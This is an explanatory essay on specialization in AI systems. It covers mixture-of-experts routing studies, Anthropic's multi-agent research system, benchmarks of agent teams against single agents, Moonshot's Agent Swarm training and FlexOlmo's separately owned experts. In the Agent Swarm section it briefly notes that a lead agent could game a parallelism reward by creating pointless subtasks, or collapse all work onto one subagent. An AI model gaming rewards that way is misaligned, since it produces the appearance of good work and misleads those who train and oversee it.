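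*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that a single description cannot capture an expert. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover many of them. This leaves the question of whether those topics are related, as anatomy and diseases are, or have nothing in common.

To find out, they used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's vectors down into thousands of features, many of which a person can name. For each expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They generated a description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. On average, an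 expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b.

Random assignment would have produced about 16.6 groups, so the features of a typical expert do have something in common. The division into 50 groups is also fine enough that a real medical expert might have features in several of them. Still, 11 groups is far from a single specialty. Lasy and colleagues think that mixing unrelated topics is useful to the model, because topics that rarely appear together can share an expert's parameters with little interference.

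### Experts for languages

The clearest specialization that affects a model's performance is in languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured how often Qwen3-30B-A3B chose each expert for text in ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use, after adjusting for the amount of text. They then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and tested the model on maths problems in that language. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

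| Language | No experts removed | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Without its Swahili experts in the early layers, the model could barely solve problems in Swahili, but its average score in the other seven languages tested fell by only 1.6 points. The damage was therefore specific to Swahili. The test of the standing committee lacked this kind of comparison. In a Chinese example, removing early experts made the model misunderstand the question, and removing late ones made it mix languages in its answer.

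Languages are easy for a router to tell apart, however. Swahili and English use mostly different words, so their tokens differ from the first layer onwards, while a legal and a medical question in English share most of their words. In the middle layers, the model relied mainly on experts that all the languages share, and removing experts exclusive to one language did little harm there. Chen and colleagues concluded that the early and late layers handle the specific language, while the middle layers do work that doesn't depend on it. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, but removing them did little harm to the model's performance in those languages, so the number of specialists is a poor guide to how much a model needs them.

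*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) identifies groups of experts for medicine, mathematics and remote sensing (the analysis of satellite and aerial images) in a model that handles both images and text. The researchers found these groups by decoding words from each expert and having another model sort the words by field. That model sometimes wrongly assigned punctuation and fragments of words to a field. Each group was more active on data from its own field throughout the model, although the size of the difference varied between layers.

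### Why the measures disagree

The researchers above often studied the same models. In OLMoE alone, they have found evidence of a committee that leads in every subject, experts with one small task, and experts that cover many unrelated topics. Comparing how a router responds to similar and dissimilar tokens makes these results easier to reconcile.

A token with the vector h gets the scores Ph, where P is the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors for the experts. The scores of two tokens therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂). If the tokens' vectors are nearly the same, this difference is close to zero, and the router picks the same experts. Xi Wang and colleagues proved a more precise version of this and confirmed it in five models.

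The reverse does not hold, because tokens with very different vectors can go to the same expert. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router's vectors for them are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A token with the vector (2, 5) scores 2 and −2, and so does a token with the vector (2, −5), because the second number does not affect the scores. An expert that receives both tokens can process them differently. So two texts that activate the same experts may still differ in ways that affect the experts' outputs but not the routing.

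Results also depend on where in a text researchers measure. Xi Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a question from a difficult exam and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. While the model was reading, the two texts activated nearly identical experts in the late layers. The activated experts diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. The researchers suggest that the late layers prepare for the start of the answer, which in this model looks much the same for every prompt. Yan Wang and colleagues measured at the last token of the prompt, where this effect should be strongest. The effect probably inflates the overlap they found between exam subjects, but their web-text results show that it cannot explain every committee.

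Task format matters as well. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual *neurons*, the units whose outputs an expert combines to produce its result. They scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution on different kinds of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks on the same content shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, while two samples of the same content in the same format shared between 61% and 67%. An audit based entirely on multiple-choice questions therefore holds format constant, and some of what its nine subjects have in common may come from the format.

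Zhou and colleagues found strong specialization by subject at this level. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% for random selection. The 13% to 23% of experts with an unusually high share of the neurons exclusive to a subject together contained 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also sent these experts more text from their own subject than from others.

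An expert can therefore contain neurons for medicine alongside neurons for code, and the router may choose it somewhat more often for medical text. Counting how often the router chooses this expert would show a mild preference for medicine, while listing the features that predict its selection would show a mixture of unrelated topics. Even individual neurons are often shared between subjects, since only 28% to 40% of the neurons important for a subject were exclusive to it.

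An expert's apparent specialty also depends on how researchers describe it. Herbst and colleagues described experts using passages where an expert had an especially large effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at the many features that lead a router to choose an expert. An expert that has its largest effect when closing LaTeX brackets may also contribute a little to processing recipes and football reports. Both descriptions would then be accurate, but neither would justify calling the expert dedicated to LaTeX.

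The label can mislead in other ways. Xi Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to the same 30 competition maths problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same author. If the three models had a fixed team of experts for each type of problem, the author should have mattered much less. The result may come from differences in style, notation or length, which a router can detect more directly than the mathematical idea.

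### Could an expert sell its services?

Companies that buy specialist services want a complete result, such as a translated contract or a checked tax return. Experts in the models that researchers have audited do not correspond to services of this kind. Some favour a subject or a language, but they perform small steps in processing a token, and each subject draws on many experts at once. The standing committee does not correspond to such a service either, because its members handle common words and sentence structure, which companies do not buy as a separate service.

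A group of experts might come closer. In *EMO*, Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min (2026) tested whether a developer could keep only the experts that matter for one field. They trained a conventional model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, then kept the quarter of its experts most relevant to each field. Its scores on the exam questions fell by about 10 percentage points, and by about 15 when they kept an eighth. The complete model had scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, so these losses removed most of its advantage over chance.

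A second model, EMO, has the same structure, but its router chooses a limited pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. A document about medicine usually stays on medicine, so the experts that serve it learn related things, although no one tells the model what the subject is. The size of the pool varies at random during training so that the model can later work with groups of experts of different sizes.

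The rule made a large difference. EMO lost about 1 point when the researchers kept only a quarter of its experts and about 3 when they kept an eighth. With all its experts, EMO roughly matched the conventional model, scoring slightly higher on MMLU and somewhat lower on several other tests. The conventional model's experts specialized in things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's formed groups for health, news reporting, American politics, and reviews of films and music. Experts can therefore specialize by subject, but in this comparison the developers had to train them to do so.

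EMO's health group still cannot run by itself. The researchers delete the unneeded experts from every layer but keep everything else, including the attention stages, the shared expert and the router, which leaves a smaller version of the whole model that is good at health questions. This version would pass the independence test of working alone, because a hospital could install and use it. But the developer decides whether to make it, who may use it and what it costs. The owner can also reverse the separation. When the researchers trained a 32-expert group further and put it back into the full model, the full model improved.

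Perfect specialization would not change the other answers either. If one expert in a model handled all patent law and nothing else, the owner could still change how often the router used it. Hu and colleagues did the equivalent when they raised or lowered the routing scores of selected experts by about a fifth, and the models' accuracy rose or fell accordingly. Like the experts in DeepSeek-V3, the patent expert could not move to another model or keep any of the money customers paid.

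The expert might have a clearer purpose than the others, since its training would have concentrated on one subject. That would matter only to the question of what its owner trained it for. A hospital's blood laboratory also has a very clear purpose, yet it belongs to the hospital. None of the five tests depends on how narrow a part's job is, because a part with a narrow job can have any form of ownership.

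Greater specialization can make a part less independent, as happened to the craftsmen in Marx's carriage workshop. The patent expert would be even more dependent, because it would need other experts to handle grammar and the attention stages to identify which earlier words matter before it could contribute anything about patents.

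## A lead agent and its subagents: Anthropic's research system

An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer can do nothing by itself, but other AI systems divide work among complete language models. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, calling a tool such as a web search, reading the result and choosing its next step until it has finished a task. In many products a *lead agent* plans a job and delegates pieces of it to *subagents*. Each subagent works in its own *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. A *scaffold* is the software that starts the agents, connects their tools and passes their messages.

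Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind in detail. The system runs the Research feature in Claude, the company's chatbot. Research answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files.

### One query through the system

In one test, Anthropic asked the system to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system handles a question like this as follows.

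1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The scaffold cuts off a context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan has to survive that.
2. The lead agent creates subagents, usually three to five at once. It tells each one what to find, what form the answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. For the board question, each subagent could take some of the companies.
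3. The subagents search at the same time, and each can use three or more tools at once. After each result, a subagent judges the quality of what it found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next search.
4. The subagents return their findings and the lead agent combines them. If something is missing, it creates more subagents or changes the plan.
5. Once the lead agent has enough material, a separate citation agent compares the report with the documents and finds the passage that supports each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations.

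A single agent failed on the board question because it searched for one thing at a time. Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

The separate context windows matter as much as the speed. A subagent can read many long web pages and return a short list, so the lead agent never has to hold the pages in its own context. Details can get lost along the way, which Anthropic compares to the game of telephone. For outputs such as code or data, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work as files and give the lead agent only a reference to them.

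Early versions of the system created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed such problems mostly by rewriting the agents' instructions. The new instructions called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple factual question, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The lead agent therefore divides the work by writing instructions for each task, under rules that Anthropic's engineers wrote beforehand.

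The 2025 system had limits that would seem strange in a human team. The lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. It could not redirect subagents while they worked, and they could not consult one another.

Anthropic said at the time that most programming tasks offered fewer chances for parallel work than research. Its programming tool, Claude Code, has since gained subagents, and developers can define custom ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of published systems.

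### The gain and its price

Anthropic compared a single agent running Claude Opus 4 with a team that had Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as the subagents. The team did 90.2% better on the company's internal research test. This is a relative improvement, so it could mean a rise from 30 points to 57 or from 50 to 95. Anthropic uses another language model to grade research reports, and found that human testers caught faults the automatic grading missed, such as the agents' preference for content farms over academic papers.

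Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The company concluded that such systems are economical only for high-value tasks.

Anthropic says these systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from a different test, BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure information on the web. Token use alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

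The 80% figure describes how closely scores tracked token use on BrowseComp, while the 90.2% figure compares two designs on a private test, so together they don't show that tokens produced 80% of the gain. Giving the single agent as many tokens as the team would separate the effect of token use from the effect of dividing the work.

### One agent against several on a similar budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google Research, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted this comparison on a large scale. They have since expanded the study to 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave all designs the same instructions and tools, and matched the number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt on average.

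They compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and the software joins their answers without checking them. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator that assigns and reviews the work, as in Anthropic's system. Members of a *decentralized* team debate until they agree, and a *hybrid* team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between members. The table gives average scores, and the last column shows the relative change from one agent to the worst and best kinds of team.

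| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, but results varied by task. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations. None needed the others' results to begin. The Minecraft tasks had steps that depended on one another. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned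 one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were redundant, and the discussion used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

Adding members makes this worse. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the average number of turns, T, that a team of n agents took:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took 7.2 turns in practice. The formula predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. It is only a rough guide, since the researchers fitted it to averages for a few team designs. They also found that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four members.

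They also proposed that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold fits the software and Minecraft results, but the best team still gained slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent already scored 63%. The researchers call the threshold their most robust finding. However, the effect that would support it, a smaller benefit from extra agents on tasks where a single agent does well, did not survive their strictest statistical check. The check did support a different effect, that teams also do better on those tasks.

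The budgets in this study were also less equal than they sound. Kim and colleagues report a matched average but describe no cap on individual runs. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) addresses this weakness by limiting the tokens that agents write in each run. The limit excludes tokens that agents read because, in a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised teams for rereading the same instructions. In Kim and colleagues' results, a single agent and a centralized team had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent achieved three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The centralized teams therefore probably used about three times as many tokens by that count, and some of the gain in finance may come from the extra tokens.

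Results are less favourable to teams in *PACE* (2026), which combines several hundred comparisons from earlier studies. In 358 comparisons with a single attempt by one agent, teams scored an average of 0.032 lower, or about three percentage points where the score is an accuracy. One study supplied half of these comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.010 when every study counts equally. Compared with one model given several attempts at the same question, teams scored 0.051 lower on average and did better in only 24% of cases. In the 114 comparisons that controlled thinking tokens or iterations, teams scored 0.012 lower.

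Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, which leave little work to divide among subagents. In newer tests on longer work, the task again matters most. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, on four benchmarks. General-purpose multi-agent methods scored lower than a single agent on terminal work and on building software from a written description. The paper's own method, which tries to avoid needless splitting, roughly matched the single agent on those two benchmarks and scored best on the other two, one of which tests research reports.

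Multi-agent systems improve speed more dependably than quality. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks that involve controlling many robot arms, either as one agent or in one of three multi-agent systems. All four setups completed between 27 and 29 tasks. The multi-agent systems were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on a typical task, and with the largest groups of robots the median time fell from 22 hours to 5.5. They also used more tokens, because more agents had more messages to read. Of the three, the system that used the fewest tokens created helpers only when there was work to share, and the one with a fixed hierarchy used 1.9 times as many. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total tokens also kept rising as the team grew, although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents.

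### When a second context window helps

Theory supports both sides of this dispute. Tran and Kiela (2026) based their case for a single agent on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an agent that receives another agent's notes has at most as much information as one that read the original. In their tests on questions that require linking several facts, teams did better by 0.077 with a limit of 100 thinking tokens, which cut the single agent off mid-reasoning. With 500 tokens or more, the single agent was slightly ahead.

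*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the theorems favouring a single agent assume its accuracy does not depend on how full its context window is. If accuracy falls as text accumulates, a team of agents with fresh context windows can make up for what it loses in handing over notes.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time. One agent completes the job 0.995^100, or about 61%, of the time. If two agents do 50 steps each and the handover between them fails one time in ten, they succeed 0.9 × 0.995^100, or about 55%, of the time, so the single agent is better. But if the first half of the job fills the single agent's context window and its accuracy falls to 99% for the remaining steps, it succeeds only 0.995^50 × 0.99^50, or about 47%, of the time, and the pair is better.

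The two agents in this example could be copies of the same model. The second agent helps because it starts with an empty context window, and it doesn't need any skill that the first one lacks.

A single agent that plays every role in a team often works too. In most multi-agent systems, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the sequence. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) replaced such teams with one agent in one long conversation, where the scaffold inserted each role's instructions when its turn came.

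A model's output depends on its weights, the text in front of it and some randomness. So if a single agent receives the same text in the same order as the team members would, its possible outputs and their probabilities are the same. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input and that the order of roles depends only on visible text. The single agent can also be cheaper to run, because the computer can reuse its intermediate results for text the model has already read, whereas separate agents have to process much of the same text again.

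In tests with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the single agent matched or slightly beat the team on all six main benchmarks when both followed a workflow from the paper's own design method. With workflows from an earlier method, it scored lower on four of the six, and the largest drop was from 72.1% to 68.4% on questions that combine facts from several articles. The single agent cost an estimated $0.53 on those questions and the team $1.44, but the estimates assumed perfect reuse of earlier results. When the researchers ran the open model Qwen3 8B themselves, the single agent took about as long as the team.

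The experiments used small, older models, mostly short tasks, and agents that take turns. They did not include a search in which 20 subagents read different material at once and together read more than any context window can hold. Anthropic's system was built for searches of that size, which a single agent can imitate only by working through the material in stages and making notes.

### Training a model to delegate: Kimi's Agent Swarm

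Anthropic's engineers taught the lead agent to delegate mainly by improving its instructions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trains its models to delegate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other company that had publicly disclosed training a lead agent this way.

Moonshot introduced its Agent Swarm feature in January 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5, which could run up to 100 subagents. In April, Kimi K2.6 raised the maximum to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. By August the feature ran on Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 2026). In October the company launched another Kimi upgrade, which China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) describes as stronger in coding and financial research.

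The lead agent can create a subagent as one of its actions, just as it can run a search. Moonshot trains only the lead agent and keeps the subagents' weights fixed. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model repeats tasks and the training software makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. Keeping the subagents fixed makes it easier to tell whether the lead agent's decisions caused a success or a failure. The rewards depend on the quality of the final result, how much work actually ran in parallel and how many subtasks the subagents completed.

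Each reward prevents a shortcut. Without a reward for parallel work, the lead agent tended to hand the whole job to one subagent, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". If parallel work alone earned rewards, the lead agent could create pointless subtasks. Moonshot also measures *critical steps*, which add up the lead agent's own steps at each stage, M, and the steps of the slowest subagent at that stage, L:

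critical steps = (M₁ + L₁) + (M₂ + L₂) + …

Suppose the lead agent takes 2 steps to assign a job to parallel subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 32 critical steps, the lead agent's 2 plus the slowest subagent's 30. Splitting the 12-step task in two doesn't change that total, but splitting the 30-step task into two of 15 reduces it to 17. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* makes the general point that more subtasks help only if they shorten the longest chain of work.

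The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) compares the swarm with a single agent on searches for long lists of facts. The swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast and raised the F1 score from about 73% to 79%. F1 combines the share of the right items that a search finds with the share of its items that are right. As in the robot-arm tests, speed improved much more than quality. Moonshot also reports that the swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3%, but it does not date the test or name the model. K2.5 scored 74.9% on BrowseComp at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*, so the lower figures are weak evidence about the current swarm. Moonshot charges significantly more credits for swarm tasks than for single-agent tasks.

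Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the swarm as an AI-designed organisation with "a boss, employees, and division of labor". Some of the company's examples sound like a team of professionals. Subagents reviewed a product launch plan as a product manager, an investor and a customer service specialist, and 20 others each rewrote *The Three-Body Problem* in the style of a different author, from Virginia Woolf to Kafka. But the subagents imitating Woolf and Kafka have the same skills and could have swapped instructions. Unlike human employees, the subagents also have no contracts, wages or other employers.

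A preview feature released with K2.6, "claw groups", comes closer to a real market. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model assigns work to a mixed group of agents and people, and that the agents can come from other vendors. Some members could then have separate owners, as happens when an orchestrator calls rival companies' models.

### How subagents do on the five tests

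Unlike an expert in DeepSeek-V3, a subagent can work alone. Sonnet 4 did research as a subagent and also answered customers directly as a product, so Anthropic trained it as a general model rather than as a helper for a particular lead agent. Moonshot keeps its subagents' weights fixed while training the lead agent, so they do not adapt to it.

The other answers are the same as for an expert. Anthropic chooses the subagent's model, writes the rules for its instructions, supplies its tools and can stop it at any time. The lead agent could not redirect a running subagent in the 2025 system, but the subagent was still limited to one task, and the scaffold did not use it again after it returned its findings. Anthropic also offered Sonnet to other customers, but it did so as the owner of the whole system. The company keeps what customers pay for better research, minus the cost of the extra tokens.

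Subagents are a better analogy than experts for a world of many AI systems, because subagents can work alone. Like the agents that prepared a financial report, they could belong to another company with little change to the five steps above. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer separate owners.

### What copies gain from working together

Comparative advantage might be a reason to specialize, but it requires workers that differ. Suppose two copies of one model each need 1 hour to write a code module and 2 hours to write its test suite. A customer wants modules with matching test suites, and the copies have six hours.

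If each copy does both jobs, it finishes a pair every 3 hours, so the two copies finish 4 pairs in 6 hours. They also finish 4 pairs if one copy writes 3 test suites while the other writes 4 modules and the remaining suite. If one copy writes only modules and the other only tests, they produce 6 modules but just 3 suites, which makes only 3 pairs. Neither copy has a comparative advantage, because both give up half a test suite for every module they write.

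If a different model replaces one copy and needs 3 hours for a module and 2 for a test suite, it is slower than the remaining copy at modules and no faster at test suites. If each works alone, the new model takes 5 hours per pair and finishes 1.2 pairs in six hours, while the copy finishes 2, for a total of 3.2. But the new model gives up one and a half suites for each module it writes, while the copy gives up only half a suite, so the new model should write tests. If it writes 3 suites and the copy writes 4 modules and 1 suite, they finish 4 pairs, so specialization raises their output by a quarter.

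The table adds a case in which the second model is faster than the copy at writing tests.

| Second worker alongside one copy | Hours per module and per test suite | Pairs without division of roles | Pairs with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A weaker model | 3 and 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| A model that is better at tests | 3 and 1 | 3.5 | 6 |

The copy and the weaker model gain from specialization, but together they only match two copies that do not specialize. The weaker model is therefore worth using only if it is cheaper to run or copies are scarce. A partner that is better than the copy at something is worth having even at the same price, and the owner might buy its services from another company or train such a model itself.

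Using several copies helps because they work in parallel and have separate context windows. One copy would need 12 hours for the 4 pairs that two copies finish in 6 hours. This is why the robot-arm systems completed about the same number of tasks as the single agent but took less time.

Anthropic's research system combined two models of different sizes, so its agents were not all copies of one model. Tests of mixed teams have so far found little benefit in combining models for its own sake. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. One exception was a team of Anthropic models with a weaker orchestrator and stronger subagents, which scored 42%, compared with 32% when all its members were strong. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher than teams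 of only the stronger model, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that an automatically designed mixture of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never clearly beat the best workflow that used only one of them.

These mixtures combined general models that are good at roughly the same things, so the models had little to offer one another and still had to coordinate. Using several agents makes more sense when they differ in ways that copying cannot remove. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists permissions, models, sensors and institutional owners among these differences. For example, if a hospital won't share its patient records with an outside research agent, an agent inside the hospital has to read them. The division of labour then results from the separate ownership.

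Copies become different as they work, which qualifies the arithmetic above. A copy that has just written a module has the code and the reasons for it in its context window. Suppose a copy needs 2 hours to test a module it wrote and 3 hours to test one it has never seen, because it has to read the code first. If two copies each write a module, testing takes 4 hours of work in total if they test their own and 6 if they test each other's. Each copy now has a comparative advantage in testing its own module, although their weights are identical. This favours splitting a project by module rather than into a coder and a tester, unless the owner wants a check by an agent that does not share the author's assumptions.

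The owner can easily transfer such an advantage. The first copy's context is text, so the scaffold can give it to another copy to read, while an experienced employee cannot pass on experience that way. The difference also disappears when the task ends unless the scaffold saves it. It could last longer if an owner kept some copies in different jobs for months and trained each one further on its own work. Their weights would then diverge, and they could become specialists. The owner could still merge what they had learned into a single model, as DeepSeek did with its separate versions for mathematics and coding.

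## Systems whose parts have different owners: FlexOlmo and Perplexity Computer

The experts in DeepSeek-V3 and the subagents in Anthropic's research system belong to the company that runs the whole system. In two other systems, the parts can have different owners. FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, lets organisations add experts that they trained on their own private data. Perplexity Computer, a commercial product, assigns parts of a task to models from rival companies. Both systems combine specialization with separate ownership, so they are useful cases for checking whether specialization causes separate ownership.

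### How FlexOlmo combines experts that trained apart

A hospital's records or a publisher's archive could improve a language model, but privacy law or commercial interest may stop the owner from sharing them. An owner that does share its data cannot easily withdraw it after a model has been trained on it. A newsletter from Ai2 (2025) quotes a WIRED journalist who compared removing data from a trained model to recovering the eggs from a finished cake.

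*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for data owners to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Each owner trains an expert on its own computers and hands over only the weights. An expert is a set of 32 feed-forward networks, one for each layer of the model. The sizes in the paper imply that each expert has about 4 billion parameters, compared with 44 million for an expert in DeepSeek-V3, which sits in a single layer.

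1. Ai2 trains an ordinary dense model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. Every data owner gets a copy.
2. The owner turns its copy into a small mixture-of-experts model with two experts. Both start with the public model's feed-forward weights.
3. The owner freezes one expert and the attention stages, so that training cannot change them, and trains the other expert on 50 billion tokens of private text.
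4. The owner also trains a router vector for its expert. This vector starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it favours similar text from the beginning.
5. Whoever runs the combined model places all the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their vectors to form the router. This step needs no training.

The frozen weights make the last step possible. All FlexOlmo experts learn to work with the vectors of the same public model, so they can also work together, whereas DeepSeek-V3's experts would be useless in another model. Without this training against a frozen model, the combined model's average score on 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and its maths score from 51.5 to 19.3.

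The router still has a weakness. Each private expert competes with the public expert during training, but never with another owner's expert, so its scores may be too high when they all compete at once. Shi and colleagues therefore give each private expert a negative bias. If x is the token's vector, r the expert's router vector, p the public expert's router vector and b the bias, the private expert outranks the public one only if:

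r·x + b > p·x

The dot stands for the multiplication DeepSeek's router uses to score its experts. Suppose a token scores 1.0 with the public expert, 1.3 with a private maths expert and 1.1 with a private code expert, and both private experts have a bias of −0.2. Their adjusted scores are 1.1 and 0.9, so only the maths expert outranks the public expert. The bias raised the average benchmark score by about one point.

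Owners can also agree to an extra step. Each picks public text that resembles its private data, and the operator uses this text to adjust all the router vectors together. That raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

### Separate training against joint training

The most informative test combined the public expert with experts for maths, code and educational text. Shi and colleagues compared this combined model with models that one developer trained on all the data together, which real data owners would not have allowed.

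| Model | Average score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Public model, trained further on maths only | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Public model, trained further on code only | 27.5 | 6.0 |
| Best earlier method for merging separate models | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Joint training, all the data and twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

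FlexOlmo gained 10.9 points over the public model, about three quarters of the 14.6 that joint training gained with all the data. It did slightly better than joint training with the same amount of computation. So separate training lowers performance, but not by much, at least for models of this size. This comparison used only four experts. The full model has eight, with four active for each token, and scored 52.4 on a wider set of tasks, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method.

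The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, is harder to interpret because the averages in its tables rose by 30% with four experts and 24% with eight. The researchers may have averaged the gains in another way.

The method may also be useful to a developer that owns all the data. Shi and colleagues added maths and code experts to a stronger public model and compared the result with OLMo 2, which Ai2 had trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. FlexOlmo scored 52.8 to OLMo 2's 49.8, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to run. If a single owner gains from training experts separately, separate training is not evidence that the experts have different owners.

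### Whether an owner can take its expert back

An operator can remove an expert without retraining by deleting its weights and its row in the router. Removing the news expert lowered the full model's scores for writing news but barely changed its scores on unrelated tasks. A WIRED article, excerpted in beSpacific's *A New Kind of AI Model Lets Data Owners Take Control*, gives the example of a magazine publisher that withdraws its expert because of a legal dispute or because it objects to how a company uses the model.

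But the publisher has already handed over a copy of its weights, and it can withdraw only if everyone who holds a copy deletes it. The model's design can't enforce this, though a contract can require it. Ai2 has published the weights of its FlexOlmo model, including the experts, so nobody could recall those. An owner could instead keep its expert on its own servers and process tokens there for the operator. The vectors would then have to travel back and forth in each of the 32 layers, which would make the model very slow, as would happen if DeepSeek-V3's experts were on different continents.

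A little of the training data can also be recovered from the weights. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents, had them continue each one ten times, and checked whether any continuation closely matched the original. The model with the maths expert matched about 70 documents, or 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on the data. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

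The optional router adjustment leaves another small trace of an owner's data. It uses public text selected by a classifier trained on that private data, and it changes every owner's vector. To remove all of a departing owner's influence, the operator would have to repeat the adjustment without the text that owner's classifier selected.

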